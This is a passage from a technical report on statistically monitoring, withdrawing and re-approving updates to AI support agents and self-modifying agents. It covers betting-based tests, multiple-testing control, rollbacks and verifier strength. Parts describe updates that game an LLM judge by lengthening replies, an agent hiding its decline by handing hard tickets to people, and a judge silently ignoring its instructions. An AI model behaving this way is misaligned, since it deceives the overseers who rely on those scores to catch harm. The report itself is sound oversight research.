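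Looking only at patients without a follow-up still gives biased evidence, because doctors tend not to follow up patients they consider healthy. The cleanest solution is to assign follow-ups at random with known probabilities. A patient whose assignment had a 20% probability then counts five times. If randomising isn't possible, the team can estimate the probabilities from records of how doctors respond to the model. Feng and colleagues compare randomised and observational data for three kinds of monitor.

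| What the monitor checks | With randomised treatment | With ordinary records |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values | Every patient has some chance of each treatment | The same, and the records contain every factor that affects both treatment and outcome |
| Predictive values in chosen subgroups | As above | As above |
| Overconfident risk predictions in subgroups | No such assumption | The records contain every factor that affects both treatment and outcome |

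With ordinary records, the monitors of predictive values also need a preliminary study after release to learn how doctors assign treatment before monitoring begins. Nobody can confirm from the records alone that they include every relevant factor. The requirement that every patient has some chance of receiving each treatment becomes harder to meet as the model improves, because doctors who trust it follow it almost every time. The monitor of overconfident predictions avoids this requirement by comparing each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient received.

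Feng and colleagues simulated 12 situations in which the risk of readmission suddenly rose. A naive monitor, which ignored the effect of treatment, detected the change fastest when the risk rose for all patients, but partly because the model's apparent predictive value had already fallen when doctors began to act on it. In other situations, this monitor was among the slowest. Among the monitors that accounted for treatment, the one that checked for overconfident predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the change. However, it can also react to a fault that affects only a very small group or that the model has had from the start.

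Randomising follow-ups sped up detection only when the change affected patients who received one. When it affected patients without a follow-up, detection was faster with ordinary records, which contained more such cases because doctors gave most patients no follow-up. For this hospital model, Feng and colleagues consider the overconfidence monitor with ordinary records a reasonable choice. The simulations tested only how well the monitors detect harm, because all the hypotheses of acceptable performance were false.

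The support agent can bias the evidence about its performance by passing tickets to people. Suppose the old version answers all 400 daily tickets and fails 20, or 5%. The updated version would fail 26 if it answered them all, but it passes 50 difficult tickets to people, including 12 it would have failed. It fails 14 of the remaining 350, so its observed failure rate falls to 4% even though the agent has become worse at the job.

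Customers may still be better off if people handle the 50 tickets well, so the team has to decide whether it is monitoring the agent or the whole service. To monitor the agent, the team can have the new version draft replies to a random sample of the tickets it hands over, and ask the reviewer to score the drafts without sending them. To monitor the service, the team can randomly assign tickets to the old and new versions and compare final outcomes, including for tickets that people completed.

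### Updates that please the evaluator

A system that proposes its own updates can also learn what its evaluator rewards. Lonkar warns that a model used as a judge may favour a candidate's style or reward replies that exploit its scoring rules. The protected verification layer in Statistical Gödel Machines keeps a candidate from editing the scoring code, but the candidate can still write replies that the judge overrates.

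Suppose the judge scores longer replies an average of 3 points higher than they deserve. An update that makes replies longer and loses 1 point of real performance then appears to gain 2, and with enough tasks it will pass at any error level. If a later update loses 5 points of real performance and makes replies longer still, a monitor that uses the same judge may measure a loss of only 2 points and raise no alarm under a 3-point margin. The bound on total loss along a chain of references can also fail if the trusted scores behind it are wrong.

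A stricter error budget can't correct a wrong score, because it limits only mistakes due to chance. In Lonkar's simulation with optimism of 0.25, the uncorrected gate accepted harmful candidates just as often with 80,000 tasks per sample as with 5,000. An evaluator that gave every version the same score would never cause a false alarm, because comparisons based on its scores could never show harm.

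Lonkar recommends using checks with a definite answer where possible, such as whether the customer received the correct refund. Otherwise, the paper recommends human reviewers who don't know which version wrote a reply. The support team can also test the judge by changing the length and tone, but not the content, of replies whose outcomes the team already knows, and seeing whether the judge's scores change.

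## Deciding when to withdraw an approval

Even with trustworthy scores, the team often can't tell whether an update is harmful, so it needs a rule for what happens to the update in the meantime. Suppose the support agent's previous version failed 5% of tasks, a rate the team knows well from long use. The team accepts an increase of up to 3 percentage points, so a new version is acceptable if it fails at most 8% of tasks. In the new version's first five weeks, the reviewer scores 500 of its tasks and fails 35, or 7%. The new version looks worse than the old one but within the margin, though its true failure rate could plausibly be anything from 5% to 9%.

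### Three policies, one stream of data

The most permissive policy keeps the update until the data show harm. The team bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at most 8%, tunes the bet to a failure rate of 12%, and withdraws approval when wealth reaches 20. At task 500, reaching that threshold takes 57 failures. With 35 failures, wealth is below 0.01 and the update stays.

An acceptable update has at most a 5% chance of ever losing its approval this way, so the policy works well when harm is mild and easy to reverse. Its weakness is that an update keeps its approval when evidence is missing, and stays in use indefinitely if nobody scores anything. A version that fails 9% of tasks is unacceptable, but even the best bet needs about 4,600 scores to show it, which takes the reviewer some 230 working days.

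Under a stricter policy, approval lapses after every 500 scored tasks unless those tasks show that the failure rate is below 8%. The team now bets against the hypothesis that the rate is at least 8%. If it tunes the bet to a failure rate of 5%, each pass multiplies wealth by 0.95/0.92 ≈ 1.033 and each failure by 0.05/0.08 = 0.625. Approval continues if wealth reaches 20 at any point in the term. For wealth to be at least 20 at task 500, there can be at most 25 failures. With 35 failures, wealth ends at about 0.2, and the approval lapses unless wealth reached 20 earlier in the term. Wealth must be reset to 1 at the start of each term, or gains from a good first term could keep the update approved after a bad second one.

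A version that fails at least 8% of tasks throughout a term has at most a 5% chance of keeping its approval at the review, however few tasks the reviewer scores. This makes the policy attractive where harm is serious. However, a version exactly as good as the old one would lose its approval at about three reviews in ten. The team may also be replacing a version that has 500 recent scores with an old one that has none.

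The team can also compare expected costs. Suppose a failed task costs $10 on average and the new version's shorter replies save $0.25 per ticket. The update pays for itself if its failure rate is below 7.5%. If the team considered all failure rates equally likely before seeing the data, Bayes' rule gives an expected rate of 36/502, or about 7.2%. With 400 tickets a day, the extra failures cost about $87 a day and the shorter replies save $100, so the team keeps the update.

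This method works best when the team can put a price on the consequences and has a long record of similar updates. Here the result is sensitive to both the price of a failure and the starting distribution. If a failure costs $12 instead of $10, the extra failures cost $104 a day and the team should withdraw the update. If earlier updates rarely changed the failure rate much, the team might start from a distribution centred on 5% that carries as much weight as 500 scored tasks. The expected rate is then 6%, and keeping the update looks clearly right. Someone who wants a particular answer can usually find prices and a starting distribution that produce it. The method also sets no limit on how often the team withdraws good updates.

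| Policy | Decision after 35 failures in 500 tasks | Where the decision would change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep until the data show harm | Keep | Withdraw at 57 failures or more |
| Lapse without fresh proof | Withdraw | Keep at 25 failures or fewer |
| Compare expected costs ($10 per failure, all rates equally likely) | Keep, narrowly | Withdraw at 37 failures or more |

For a weekly edit to the instructions, a reasonable default is to keep the update until the data show harm, but to end the approval if the team hasn't collected a minimum number of trusted scores by a fixed date. Full lapsing makes more sense for updates that could do lasting damage. Expected costs are most useful before release, for choosing the margin, the length of a term and the alarm level. The team has to choose its policy before it sees the scores, because the first two policies in the table give opposite answers when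 there are between 26 and 56 failures.

### When the evidence for an approval fades

Suppose the team bet against the hypothesis that the new version was no better than the old one, and the approval gate passed the new version when wealth reached 100. The team continued the bet on later scores, and wealth has since fallen to 0.5.

The original error guarantee still holds, whatever the later scores are. By Ville's inequality, a useless candidate had at most a 1% chance of *ever* reaching 100. But the guarantee is about how often the gate makes mistakes, not how strong the evidence is today. Taken together, all the scores so far no longer support the claim that the update is an improvement.

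The gambler's later losses do not show that the update is harmful either. The early wins may have been luck, the tickets may have changed, or the update may be a real improvement, but a smaller one than the gambler bet on. In *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009) simulated this last case with 10,000 tosses of a coin that landed heads about 63% of the time. A gambler bet against fairness as if the coin landed heads 75% of the time. Wealth peaked at about 7 × 10¹⁵ and ended at 2.2, although the coin was unfair throughout. The team therefore still needs evidence from its harm monitor to withdraw the update.

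The peak of 100 overstates the strength of the evidence. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, doubling the money or losing it all. Average wealth stays at 1, but the average peak is 6 after ten tosses and 51 after a hundred. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, point out that the average peak can grow without limit even when the hypothesis is true. The peak is therefore not an e-process, and the team can't average it with other wealth or use it in a procedure that requires an e-process. The team can still use the peak to calculate a p-value, because Shafer and colleagues show that one divided by the peak, here 0.01, is a valid p-value.

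A gambler can protect part of the winnings by planning for losses from the start. Dawid, de Rooij and colleagues (2010), in *Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability*, proved exactly how much. Let $m$ be the highest wealth so far. An increasing function $F$, called an adjuster, turns the peak into wealth that a second gambler could be sure to hold if and only if

$$\int_1^\infty \frac{F(m)}{m^2}\,dm \le 1.$$

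One such function is $F(m)=\sqrt m-1$, for which the integral is 2 − 1 = 1. After a peak of 100, the adjusted value is $F(100)=9$, and it won't fall below 9 whatever happens next.

The proof by Dawid and colleagues shows where the 9 comes from. The second gambler divides the starting stake among many copies of the first, each of which quits at a different target. For the square-root adjuster, a share $1-1/\sqrt u$ of the stake goes to copies with targets of $u$ or less. Once wealth has peaked at 100, the copies that received 90% of the stake have quit with winnings of 9 in total. The remaining 10% is still in play and is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

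Other adjusters preserve more of a very high peak than the square root does, but less of a modest one. Choe and Ramdas recommend $(m-1-\ln m)/(\ln m)^2$ as a default. It preserves 4.5 from a peak of 100, but 118 from a peak of 10,000, compared with 99 for the square root. Choe and Ramdas also extend the theory from single probability distributions to e-processes for broad hypotheses such as "no better".

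A gambler who insures half the stake with the square-root adjuster holds at least 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.75 in the example, instead of 0.5. But to be sure of holding 20, this gambler may have to wait until an uninsured one has 35. The team has to choose the adjuster in advance, because waiting to see the peak and then picking the adjuster that gives the highest value would exaggerate the evidence again.

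Later data can also contradict earlier data. Suppose a 95% confidence sequence for the new version's failure rate ran from 2% to 5% after 1,000 tasks and runs from 6% to 8% after 6,000. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate, so any two intervals should overlap. If they don't, either the sequence is among the 5% that miss the true rate at some point, or the rate was not constant. A change in the rate is usually the most likely explanation. This argument doesn't apply to sequences that track a moving average, because the average can move enough that later intervals don't overlap earlier ones.

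Non-overlapping intervals are therefore a reason to look for a cause, but they are not enough on their own to justify withdrawing the approval. Some software reports only the values that all the intervals so far have in common. It would report an empty range in this example, so the team should make sure its monitor treats that as a warning.

### Fifty monitors at once

A company that runs fifty agents, each with a recent update, needs fifty monitors. If all the updates are acceptable and each monitor has a 5% lifetime limit, the company can expect up to 2.5 false withdrawals. It can instead set each limit at 0.1%, so that each alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1,000. The chance of even one false withdrawal among the fifty, called the familywise error rate, is then at most 5%.

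The stricter false-alarm limit lengthens the delay only moderately, because wealth grows exponentially when an update is harmful. In the earlier example, with a failure-rate limit of 5% and a true failure rate of 8%, making the false-alarm limit 50 times smaller makes the average delay only 2.3 times as long, raising it from about 370 tasks to about 855.

A less strict goal is to limit the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of withdrawals that are false. The e-BH procedure does this by ranking the monitors by wealth. With 50 monitors and a 5% limit, it finds the largest $k$ for which the top $k$ monitors each have a wealth of at least $1{,}000/k$, and withdraws those $k$ updates. A single harmful update still needs a wealth of 1,000 to be withdrawn, but if ten are harmful, each needs only 100, which takes about 570 tasks to reach.

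Controlling the false discovery rate suits a company that expects many harmful updates and can tolerate occasionally withdrawing a good one. But whether an update keeps its approval then depends on the other updates. An update with a wealth of 110 keeps its approval if the other 49 show little evidence of harm, but loses it if nine of them also pass 100. The engineers responsible for the update may find that hard to accept.

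As data keep arriving, new scores for one update can also remove the support for withdrawing another, as Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025) found in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*. With two monitors and a 5% false discovery rate, e-BH withdraws one update if its wealth is at least 40, or both if each has at least 20. If update A has a wealth of 30 and update B has 25, both lose their approval. If new scores then reduce B's wealth to 15, e-BH no longer supports withdrawing either update, even though A's wealth is still 30.

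Using each monitor's peak would prevent such reversals, but it breaks the guarantee. Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed two dependent monitors for which the error rate was about 8% above its nominal level, or about 5.4% instead of 5%. Adjusters restore the guarantee but make detection slower. With the square-root adjuster, a peak of 1,000 counts as only about 31. At least 33 of the fifty updates would have to reach that peak before e-BH could withdraw any of them, whereas with separate 0.1% limits, any update that reached it would be withdrawn on its own.

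A company running a live service can avoid most of this problem by freezing a monitor's wealth when it withdraws the update. The wealth for updates A and B then stays at 30 and 25, and both withdrawals stand. Tavyrikov and colleagues note that e-BH is valid when each monitor stops at its own stopping time, so the company doesn't need an adjuster.

That guarantee holds only if each monitor's bets are fair given everything that *any* monitor has seen. If a payment outage shows up first in one agent's scores, someone who sees them can predict failures by another agent and stop that agent's monitor at a favourable moment. Choe and Ramdas demonstrated the effect with a betting test that was valid only for someone who couldn't see the raw data. When they stopped it after five zeros in a row in those data, its average wealth was 1.39, even though the hypothesis was true. *Anytime-valid FDR control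 with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) gives conditions under which separately built monitors remain valid together. One is that the model linking outcomes to observed circumstances doesn't change over time, which is a strong assumption for live tickets.

Separate limits of 0.1% don't need this extra condition. They bound the probability that wealth ever reaches 1,000, and Choe and Ramdas show that such a bound still holds when people have information the monitor doesn't use. Separate limits are the better choice for most companies because they are simple to explain, later data can't reverse a withdrawal, and one agent's monitor never depends on another's.

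### Revising earlier decisions

New updates also keep arriving, so the number of monitors isn't fixed. Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, extend e-BH to a stream of hypotheses with no set end. Each hypothesis $i$ gets a weight $\gamma_i$, and the weights add up to at most 1. Applied to withdrawals, the rule withdraws update $i$ when its evidence of harm reaches

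$$\frac{1}{k\,\alpha\,\gamma_i},$$

where $k$ is the total number of withdrawals, including this one. With α = 5% and $\gamma_i = 1/[i(i+1)]$, the tenth update needs 2,200 if it is the only one withdrawn, but only 440 if it is the fifth. An update can therefore lose its approval months later without any new data about it, because other updates have failed in the meantime.

Under this rule, a hypothesis that isn't rejected today can be rejected later, but a rejection can't be reversed. Fischer and colleagues believe that "reversing rejections should be forbidden", because people act on a rejection and undoing a change to a website, for example, takes time and money. Approving an update means rejecting the hypothesis that it is no better. In a series of approval tests under their rule, an update could therefore be approved late, but its approval could never be withdrawn. A team that wants to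 withdraw approvals has to run a second series of tests, for harm.

In Fisher's *Online Control of the False Discovery Rate under "Decision Deadlines"* (2021), each hypothesis gets an immediate preliminary decision, which the analyst can revise until a preset deadline. A support team could similarly put each update on probation for 30 days before making the approval final. Fischer and colleagues note that Fisher's framework doesn't explicitly forbid changing a rejected hypothesis back to accepted before the deadline, but that its procedures never do so. A probation that can end in withdrawal therefore still needs a separate test for harm.

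### Graded responses

Before withdrawing a suspect update, the team can stop approving further updates or reduce the share of traffic that the suspect version handles. It can also return to an earlier version, or suspend the agent and let people answer the tickets. One wealth process can trigger the first three of these steps without correction for multiple tests, because an acceptable update has at most a $1/w$ chance of ever reaching wealth $w$. The following plan uses the example with a limit of 5% and a true failure rate of 8%.

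| Response | Trigger | Chance of a false trigger | Average delay | Who else may order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze further updates | Wealth of 5 | At most 20% | 200 tasks | Anyone on the team |
| Cut exposure to 5% of traffic | Wealth of 20 | At most 5% | 370 tasks | The engineer on duty |
| Return to an earlier version | Wealth of 100 | At most 1% | 570 tasks | The engineer on duty |
| Suspend the agent | The earlier version also breaks the limit, or a hard limit applies | Depends on the check | Depends on the check | The engineer on duty, who then informs the head of support |

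A freeze has few downsides and keeps the cause easy to find, since each further update would add another possible explanation for the failures. Cutting exposure prevents more harm. If the update handles all 400 daily tickets and the reviewer scores 20 of them, waiting until the wealth reaches 100 allows about 340 failures beyond the limit. Cutting exposure to 5% when the wealth reaches 20 reduces that to about 230. The test doesn't slow down, because the update still handles 20 tickets a day, as many as the reviewer scores.

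Reducing exposure should be easier than restoring it. An engineer who sees something alarming should be able to pull an update without waiting for a test. These manual withdrawals don't affect the monitor's false-alarm limit, which covers only the alarms that the monitor raises. The team should record them separately, or it will eventually judge the monitor unreliable because of withdrawals that a cautious engineer made. The team should require approval from someone who didn't write the update before lifting a freeze or expanding traffic again. An agent that writes its own updates should have no way to cancel any of these responses.

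Some events call for action without a test. A test is for inferring an unknown rate from a sample, which is unnecessary if the log shows that the agent used a forbidden tool or sent one customer's data to another. Lonkar recommends that each mandatory check specify its input, the meaning of pass and fail, its version, its owner and what happens on failure. Ordinary code can enforce permissions, network restrictions and spending limits. Lonkar would let a learned classifier help sort cases, but would not rely on it as the only safeguard where a violation is unacceptable.

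A hard limit can also make sense when the cause is uncertain. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes a customer's account, and the engineer on duty thinks there is a 10% chance that the latest update is responsible. If it is, the engineer expects another deletion, costing $50,000, before the investigation ends. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 10% of $50,000, or $5,000. If returning to the old version for a day costs $500, the engineer should do it at once, even though the update probably didn't cause the deletion.

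### Approving a withdrawn update again

After a withdrawal, the team usually wants to repair the update and try again. Under Lonkar's rule, test results that someone has used to modify a candidate no longer count as fresh evidence for the modified version, so the repaired update needs new data. An unchanged version needs new data too. If the team blames the withdrawal on a payment outage that has since ended, it has to show that the version performs well now, and the scores that led to the original approval can't show that.

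The resubmitted update also counts as a new test in the series of approval tests. Under the lifetime budget of 5% described earlier, the first test required a wealth of 40. If the team has already opened four tests, the resubmission is the fifth and requires 600. The team should also set the comparator again, because the version now in use may not be the one the update originally replaced.

Withdrawing an update doesn't restore the error level that its approval used. The error budget limits the chance that the gate ever approves a useless change, and an approval still counts if the update is later withdrawn. If withdrawals restored the error level, a team could keep resubmitting a useless update at the first test's level of 2.5%. After 28 attempts, the chance of at least one approval could exceed 50%.

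Some formal models of approval don't allow withdrawal. In their study of bio-creep, Feng and colleagues assume that companies have no interest in approving older models, so the number of the approved version can never go down. Sengupta's SEA system issues a certificate each round that records whether it accepted, held or rejected a change, or found no solution. None of these outcomes reverses an earlier acceptance. A team that approves, monitors, withdraws and re-approves changes is therefore combining methods whose guarantees were proved separately.

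Some ways of combining the gate and the monitor are valid. If the gate has at most a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular update and the monitor has at most a 5% chance of wrongly withdrawing it, the chance of either mistake is at most 10% by the union bound. The monitor can also reuse the gate's data-collection system without affecting its guarantee, as long as its bets are fair given everything already observed.

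Withdrawing one update can undermine the approval of a later one. Suppose the team approved update 7 because it improved on a system that already included update 6. If the team now withdraws only update 6, nobody has tested the remaining combination, and the certificate for update 7 doesn't cover it. Reducing traffic to a suspect version can also distort the tests. If engineers move the most valuable customers off that version first, the remaining tickets no longer represent the service, and both the monitor and any later approval test will measure something different. Assigning the remaining traffic at random avoids this.

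An update whose true performance is close to the margin can also cycle between approval and withdrawal. The rising wealth requirement makes each return harder, but none of the guarantees above limits the number of cycles or the harm to customers during them. A simple precaution is to let a version return only once. If it is withdrawn again, the team has to change it and submit it as a new candidate.

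### Shifting weight instead of withdrawing

All these rules treat approval as a yes-or-no decision. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) instead describes a system for medical prediction models whose patients and treatments keep changing. The system divides weight among all the versions proposed so far and moves weight away from those that perform badly. It can also abstain from a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty δ.

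The method, called learning-to-approve (L2A), builds on the exponentially weighted average forecaster. In its simplest form, this multiplies an option's weight by $e^{-\eta}$ for each unit of loss, where η controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose the old and new versions of the support agent start with equal weights, η is 0.1, and the reviewer scores 500 tasks from each. If the old version fails 25 and the new one 40, the new version's share falls from 50% to

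$$\frac{e^{-0.1\times 40}}{e^{-0.1\times 25}+e^{-0.1\times 40}} \approx 18\%.$$

If the failure rates stay the same for another 500 tasks per version, the share falls to about 5%. Withdrawal is gradual, and the new version can regain weight if it later does better.

L2A applies this weighting to whole approval strategies instead of single versions. Some strategies assume that most updates are beneficial and that past performance predicts future performance. Others give new versions little weight until they have been tested thoroughly. L2A uses monitoring data to learn which strategy suits current conditions, and gives weight only to choices whose upper confidence limit on risk is below or close to the penalty for abstaining.

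Feng's guarantee concerns the average loss over the whole period of $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{risk}_t\right] \le \delta + \epsilon,$$

where ε is a margin chosen in advance. Suppose the support team considers handing a ticket to a person as costly as a 10% chance of failure, and sets ε at 2 points. The average loss, including the cost of handovers, would then be at most 12%, even if every proposed update were bad. Abstaining makes this possible, because the system can always fall back on an option with a known cost.

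The guarantee holds only if conditions change by no more than a known amount between steps. Feng chose this assumption as a compromise. Approval tests that control the error rate over time usually assume a fixed population, while methods that allow arbitrary, even adversarial, changes give limits too wide to be useful over realistic periods. L2A also needs correct labels for a random sample of cases at every step. In simulations and on real data, it abstained more when performance often dropped and approved improvements quickly when conditions were stable.

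L2A would need some changes to work for a support agent. It can average the numerical predictions of several models, but not written replies to a customer, so the team would have to use the weights as shares of traffic and keep every version with a positive weight in working order. The team would also need enough staff to take over most tickets in a bad week. Otherwise, the cost of abstaining would rise just when the system abstained most.

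A limit on average loss also allows low losses in some months to offset a very high loss in another. With a limit of 12%, a system with a loss of 8% in each of eleven months could have a loss of 56% in the twelfth and still comply. That may be acceptable for delayed replies, but not for wrongly deleted accounts, so a team that shifts weight among versions still needs hard limits and a way to withdraw a version entirely.

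## Restoring the earlier system

After withdrawing an approval, the support team has to decide what to remove. Suppose eight updates have gone live this month and the agent's failure rate has risen from 3% to 8%. A holdback that still runs last month's version fails 3% of tasks, so the updates account for the whole increase. The quickest remedy is to restore last month's version and look for the cause afterwards. This stops the extra failures the same day, but customers lose any improvements from the harmless updates.

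Searching for the cause while the agent serves customers takes much longer than a full rollback. A common method is to remove half of the updates, check whether the failure rate recovers, and repeat with the half that contains the fault. In each round, the reviewer needs about 230 scored tasks to tell a failure rate of 3% from one of 8% with at most a 5% chance of error either way. Eight updates take three rounds, or about 690 tasks, which is seven weeks of work at 20 tasks a day. Removing one update at a time takes up to seven rounds and 1,600 tasks. After a full rollback, the team can run the same search on stored tickets without sending the replies, as fast as it can score them.

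Halving works when one update causes the failures by itself. But suppose update 3 tells the agent to ask customers to confirm before it issues a refund, and update 6 closes any ticket after ten minutes without a reply. Each works well alone, but together they close tickets while customers are still looking for their order numbers. If the two updates fall in different halves, removing either half fixes the problem, so the search identifies one update as the cause and misses the other. Switching each update on or off at random for every stored ticket is more informative. Every ticket then provides evidence about all eight updates, and about a quarter of the tickets run with both updates 3 and 6 on.

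That search needs any combination of updates to run, and often some can't. An instruction to use a new refund form fails if the form is missing. The team therefore needs a dependency record, which lists what each update requires, what it changes and which version the team tested it on. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, build part of this record into a research agent that revises its own search methods as it works. Each component declares what it depends on, and activating a component $p$ produces both a changed system and an undo:

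$$e_p(\Gamma) = (\Gamma', u_p), \qquad u_p(\Gamma') \simeq \Gamma.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the running system, $e_p$ activates the component and $u_p$ removes what it registered, leaving the other components unchanged. The agent can therefore withdraw one revision without losing the results of its search so far. The equivalence covers only what the component registered. Nobody would have declared the dependency between updates 3 and 6, because it arises from how long customers take to reply.

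### Later updates built on the withdrawn one

When a team removes an update, the certificates for later updates no longer apply, because the team tested those updates on a version that included the removed one. The problem grows when approvals build on earlier ones, as in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), where an agent edits its own weights overnight and each accepted edit becomes part of the baseline for the next night's tests.

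Those certificates may have been correct when issued but be wrong now. Suppose the support agent succeeds at 95% of tasks before update 6 and 92% after it. Update 7 then raises the success rate to 94% by making better use of a form that update 6 introduced. Approving update 7 was correct, because it gained 2 points over the version in use. But if the team removes only update 6, update 7 will send customers to a missing form, and the success rate might be 93%. Returning to the version before update 6 would restore the 95% rate.

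The team should therefore restore the version that preceded the withdrawn update, because the team has already approved and used that exact combination. It can then test the later updates again in new tests, one at a time, each against the version in use at that point. If a later update fixed a security hole, the team may have to keep that update and treat the untested combination as an emergency measure, sending it little traffic until it passes a test.

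### When no single update is to blame

An agent can also get worse as many small changes accumulate. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, studied agents that respond to a failure by writing themselves a new rule, such as one to check a file path before deleting anything. A separate program that the agent can't edit decides whether to keep the rule. It reruns up to three sessions in which the failure occurred and up to two that had scored well on at least one measure. The rule stays if, on a scale from 0 to 1, it raises the target score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and lowers no score in any session by 0.05 or more.

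The study covered 16 runs, with four language models on four sets of tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate rejected 383 of them based on reruns. Of those, 211 (55%) fixed the failures that prompted them but damaged protected behaviour, and the other 172 did not fix their original failures. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211.

That count could be too low or too high. Two protected sessions can reveal few side effects, so some harmful rules probably passed. But a drop of 0.05 on any measure in any of the five reruns was enough for rejection, and language models behave differently from run to run, so chance may explain some of the 211 rejections. Tayebati and colleagues didn't repeat the reruns to see how often the verdict changed.

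When the gate couldn't rerun a session, it checked the next three sessions instead. If it had no record of how often the failure had occurred, it assumed a rate of 100%, so one session without the failure was enough to keep the rule. All four runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, used this weaker test, and it rejected no rules.

Agents with the harness scored higher than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. Tayebati and colleagues didn't run a version of the harness that admits every proposed rule without testing it, so the study can't show how much the gate contributed. The harness cost 1.72 times as much to run as the unmodified agent and took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

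In one run, GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, while its number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Its average score was 0.017 above the unmodified agent's in the first quarter of the tasks and 0.016 below it in the last. If the 57 added rules contributed equally to this decline, each lowered the score by less than 0.001, far too little for a gate with a margin of 0.05 to detect. The score may have fallen because the rules contradicted one another or because the agent had too much text to read.

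This is weak evidence that accumulation is generally harmful. Tayebati and colleagues had such data for five runs, three of which had upward trends. The decline has a p-value of 0.022, which would not be significant at the 5% level after correcting for five runs.

### Re-testing the whole set

The harness includes a safeguard against this problem. It reruns all the stored cases with every active rule switched on, and the whole set fails if any score in any case has dropped by 0.05 or more. Gains elsewhere don't make up for a drop. Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons why this safeguard could not have caught the decline:

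- It reruns only sessions in which the agent had failed on some measure, while the decline was spread over all the tasks.
- It looks for drops of at least 0.05 in single cases, while the average deficit at the end was only 0.016.
- A rerun may not reproduce which rules the agent looks up during live work.

Comparing the agent with an unmodified one on the same tasks did reveal the decline. The support team can do the same by running a fixed reference version on a random sample of live tickets. If the current version falls behind, the team may find no single rule to remove, but it can remove or merge rules in groups and test each smaller set as a candidate. *Sports Agent* (2026) takes this approach in a system that answers questions about data. It tests individually approved edits together, merges them and accepts the result only if the whole system is not materially worse.

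When the model changes, the team should also test whether old rules are still needed. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that temporary workarounds can become standing rules as updates accumulate. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of rules for coding agents, the author knew of no earlier work that tested whether such rules were still necessary after a model update. Removing a rule is also an update, which the team can approve as a neutral change if any loss is within the margin.

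### Two conditions for changes without human approval

Someone also has to decide which changes an agent may make unsupervised. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, base this decision on a measurement of the evaluator that approves changes (the verifier) and a measurement of the process for undoing them.

Verifier strength, σ, measures how well the verifier agrees with a trusted reference. Both judge the same set of the agent's attempts as pass or fail. Let $a$ be the number that both pass, $d$ the number that both fail, $b$ the number that only the verifier passes and $c$ the number that only the reference passes. Then

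$$\sigma = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Perfect agreement scores 1. For a verifier that always gives the same answer, the formula becomes 0/0, so the score is set to 0 by convention. Simple accuracy would hide this fault, because a judge that passes every ticket agrees with the support team's reviewer 95% of the time if the agent succeeds at 95% of tasks.

Wang and Qi measured a language-model judge on 80 attempts at airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ²-bench. The judge agreed with the reference on 68 attempts, passing 30 and failing 38. It also passed 4 attempts that the reference failed and failed 8 that the reference passed, so σ is about 0.70. The 80 attempts came from only 20 tasks, and the judge repeated its mistakes whenever a task recurred. All four wrong passes were on one task. The 95% interval for σ is therefore wide, from 0.36 to 1.

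Recoverability has three parts:

- Re-approval, $g$, is 0 if the platform kept the old version and can simply put it back. It is 1 if someone or something has to write an undo, which then needs the verifier's approval.
- Restoration fidelity, ρ, is the share of a fixed set of probe tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change.
- Blast radius, β, is the share of probe tasks whose outcome differs while the change is live.

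Because an agent's results vary from run to run, Wang and Qi also ran the unchanged agent twice. They attribute a difference to a change only if it is larger than the difference between those two runs.

Their rule lets a change go live without human approval only if $g = 0$ and σ meets a set minimum. If either measurement is missing, the platform refuses the change and records what is missing. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Even a strong verifier makes some mistakes, which are hard to reverse without a stored copy. If the verifier is weak, the platform would keep replacing one poor change with another, even if each were easy to undo.

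On Wang and Qi's platform, edits to prompts, tools and skills may run unattended. Updates to model weights need a person's approval, even though the platform keeps the old weights, because the verifier for these updates is a type of judge that failed in testing.

### A judge that ignored part of its instructions

That failure occurred in a language model that scored the diversity of training data from 0 to 1. Its instructions were to lower the score when a few source tasks supplied most of the examples. Wang and Qi tested four levels of this imbalance, with ten runs at each. For data sets built from three source tasks, the model returned 0.250 in all 40 runs. It gave the same score when they deleted every mention of imbalance from its input. Nobody had noticed the failure because the platform always received a number.

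Across 1,720 calls, 9 of 37 configurations gave the same score at all four levels. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, but 33 of the 37 configurations used that model, so this count alone doesn't show that the model caused the problem. But both larger models responded to imbalance on identical inputs. The smallest model also responded on some data sets with more source tasks, so a team that tested it only on those would have approved it.

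Wang and Qi recommend two inexpensive tests. The first deletes the property that the judge is supposed to assess and checks that its scores change. The second checks that the settings in each request take effect. Three of their own settings did not, in one case because a company gateway had silently removed the required output format. A more specific instruction, to give at most 0.10 when one source supplied more than half of the examples, raised the judge's compliance from 0 of 30 runs under the original wording to 30 of 30.

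The experiments didn't establish how strong a verifier needs to be. Wang and Qi weakened the reference by reversing some of its verdicts at random, then used it to choose among eight candidate prompts. As σ fell from 1 to about 0, the gap in success rate between the chosen prompt and the one a perfect verifier would choose grew by 6.7 points. With only 20 test tasks, this trend could easily be chance, and confirming it would take about 220 tasks. They found no trend in a second domain, retail, but the candidate prompts there were too similar for a useful test.

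### Stored copies and regenerated undos

The recoverability experiments gave clearer results, though they covered only prompt edits on the airline tasks.

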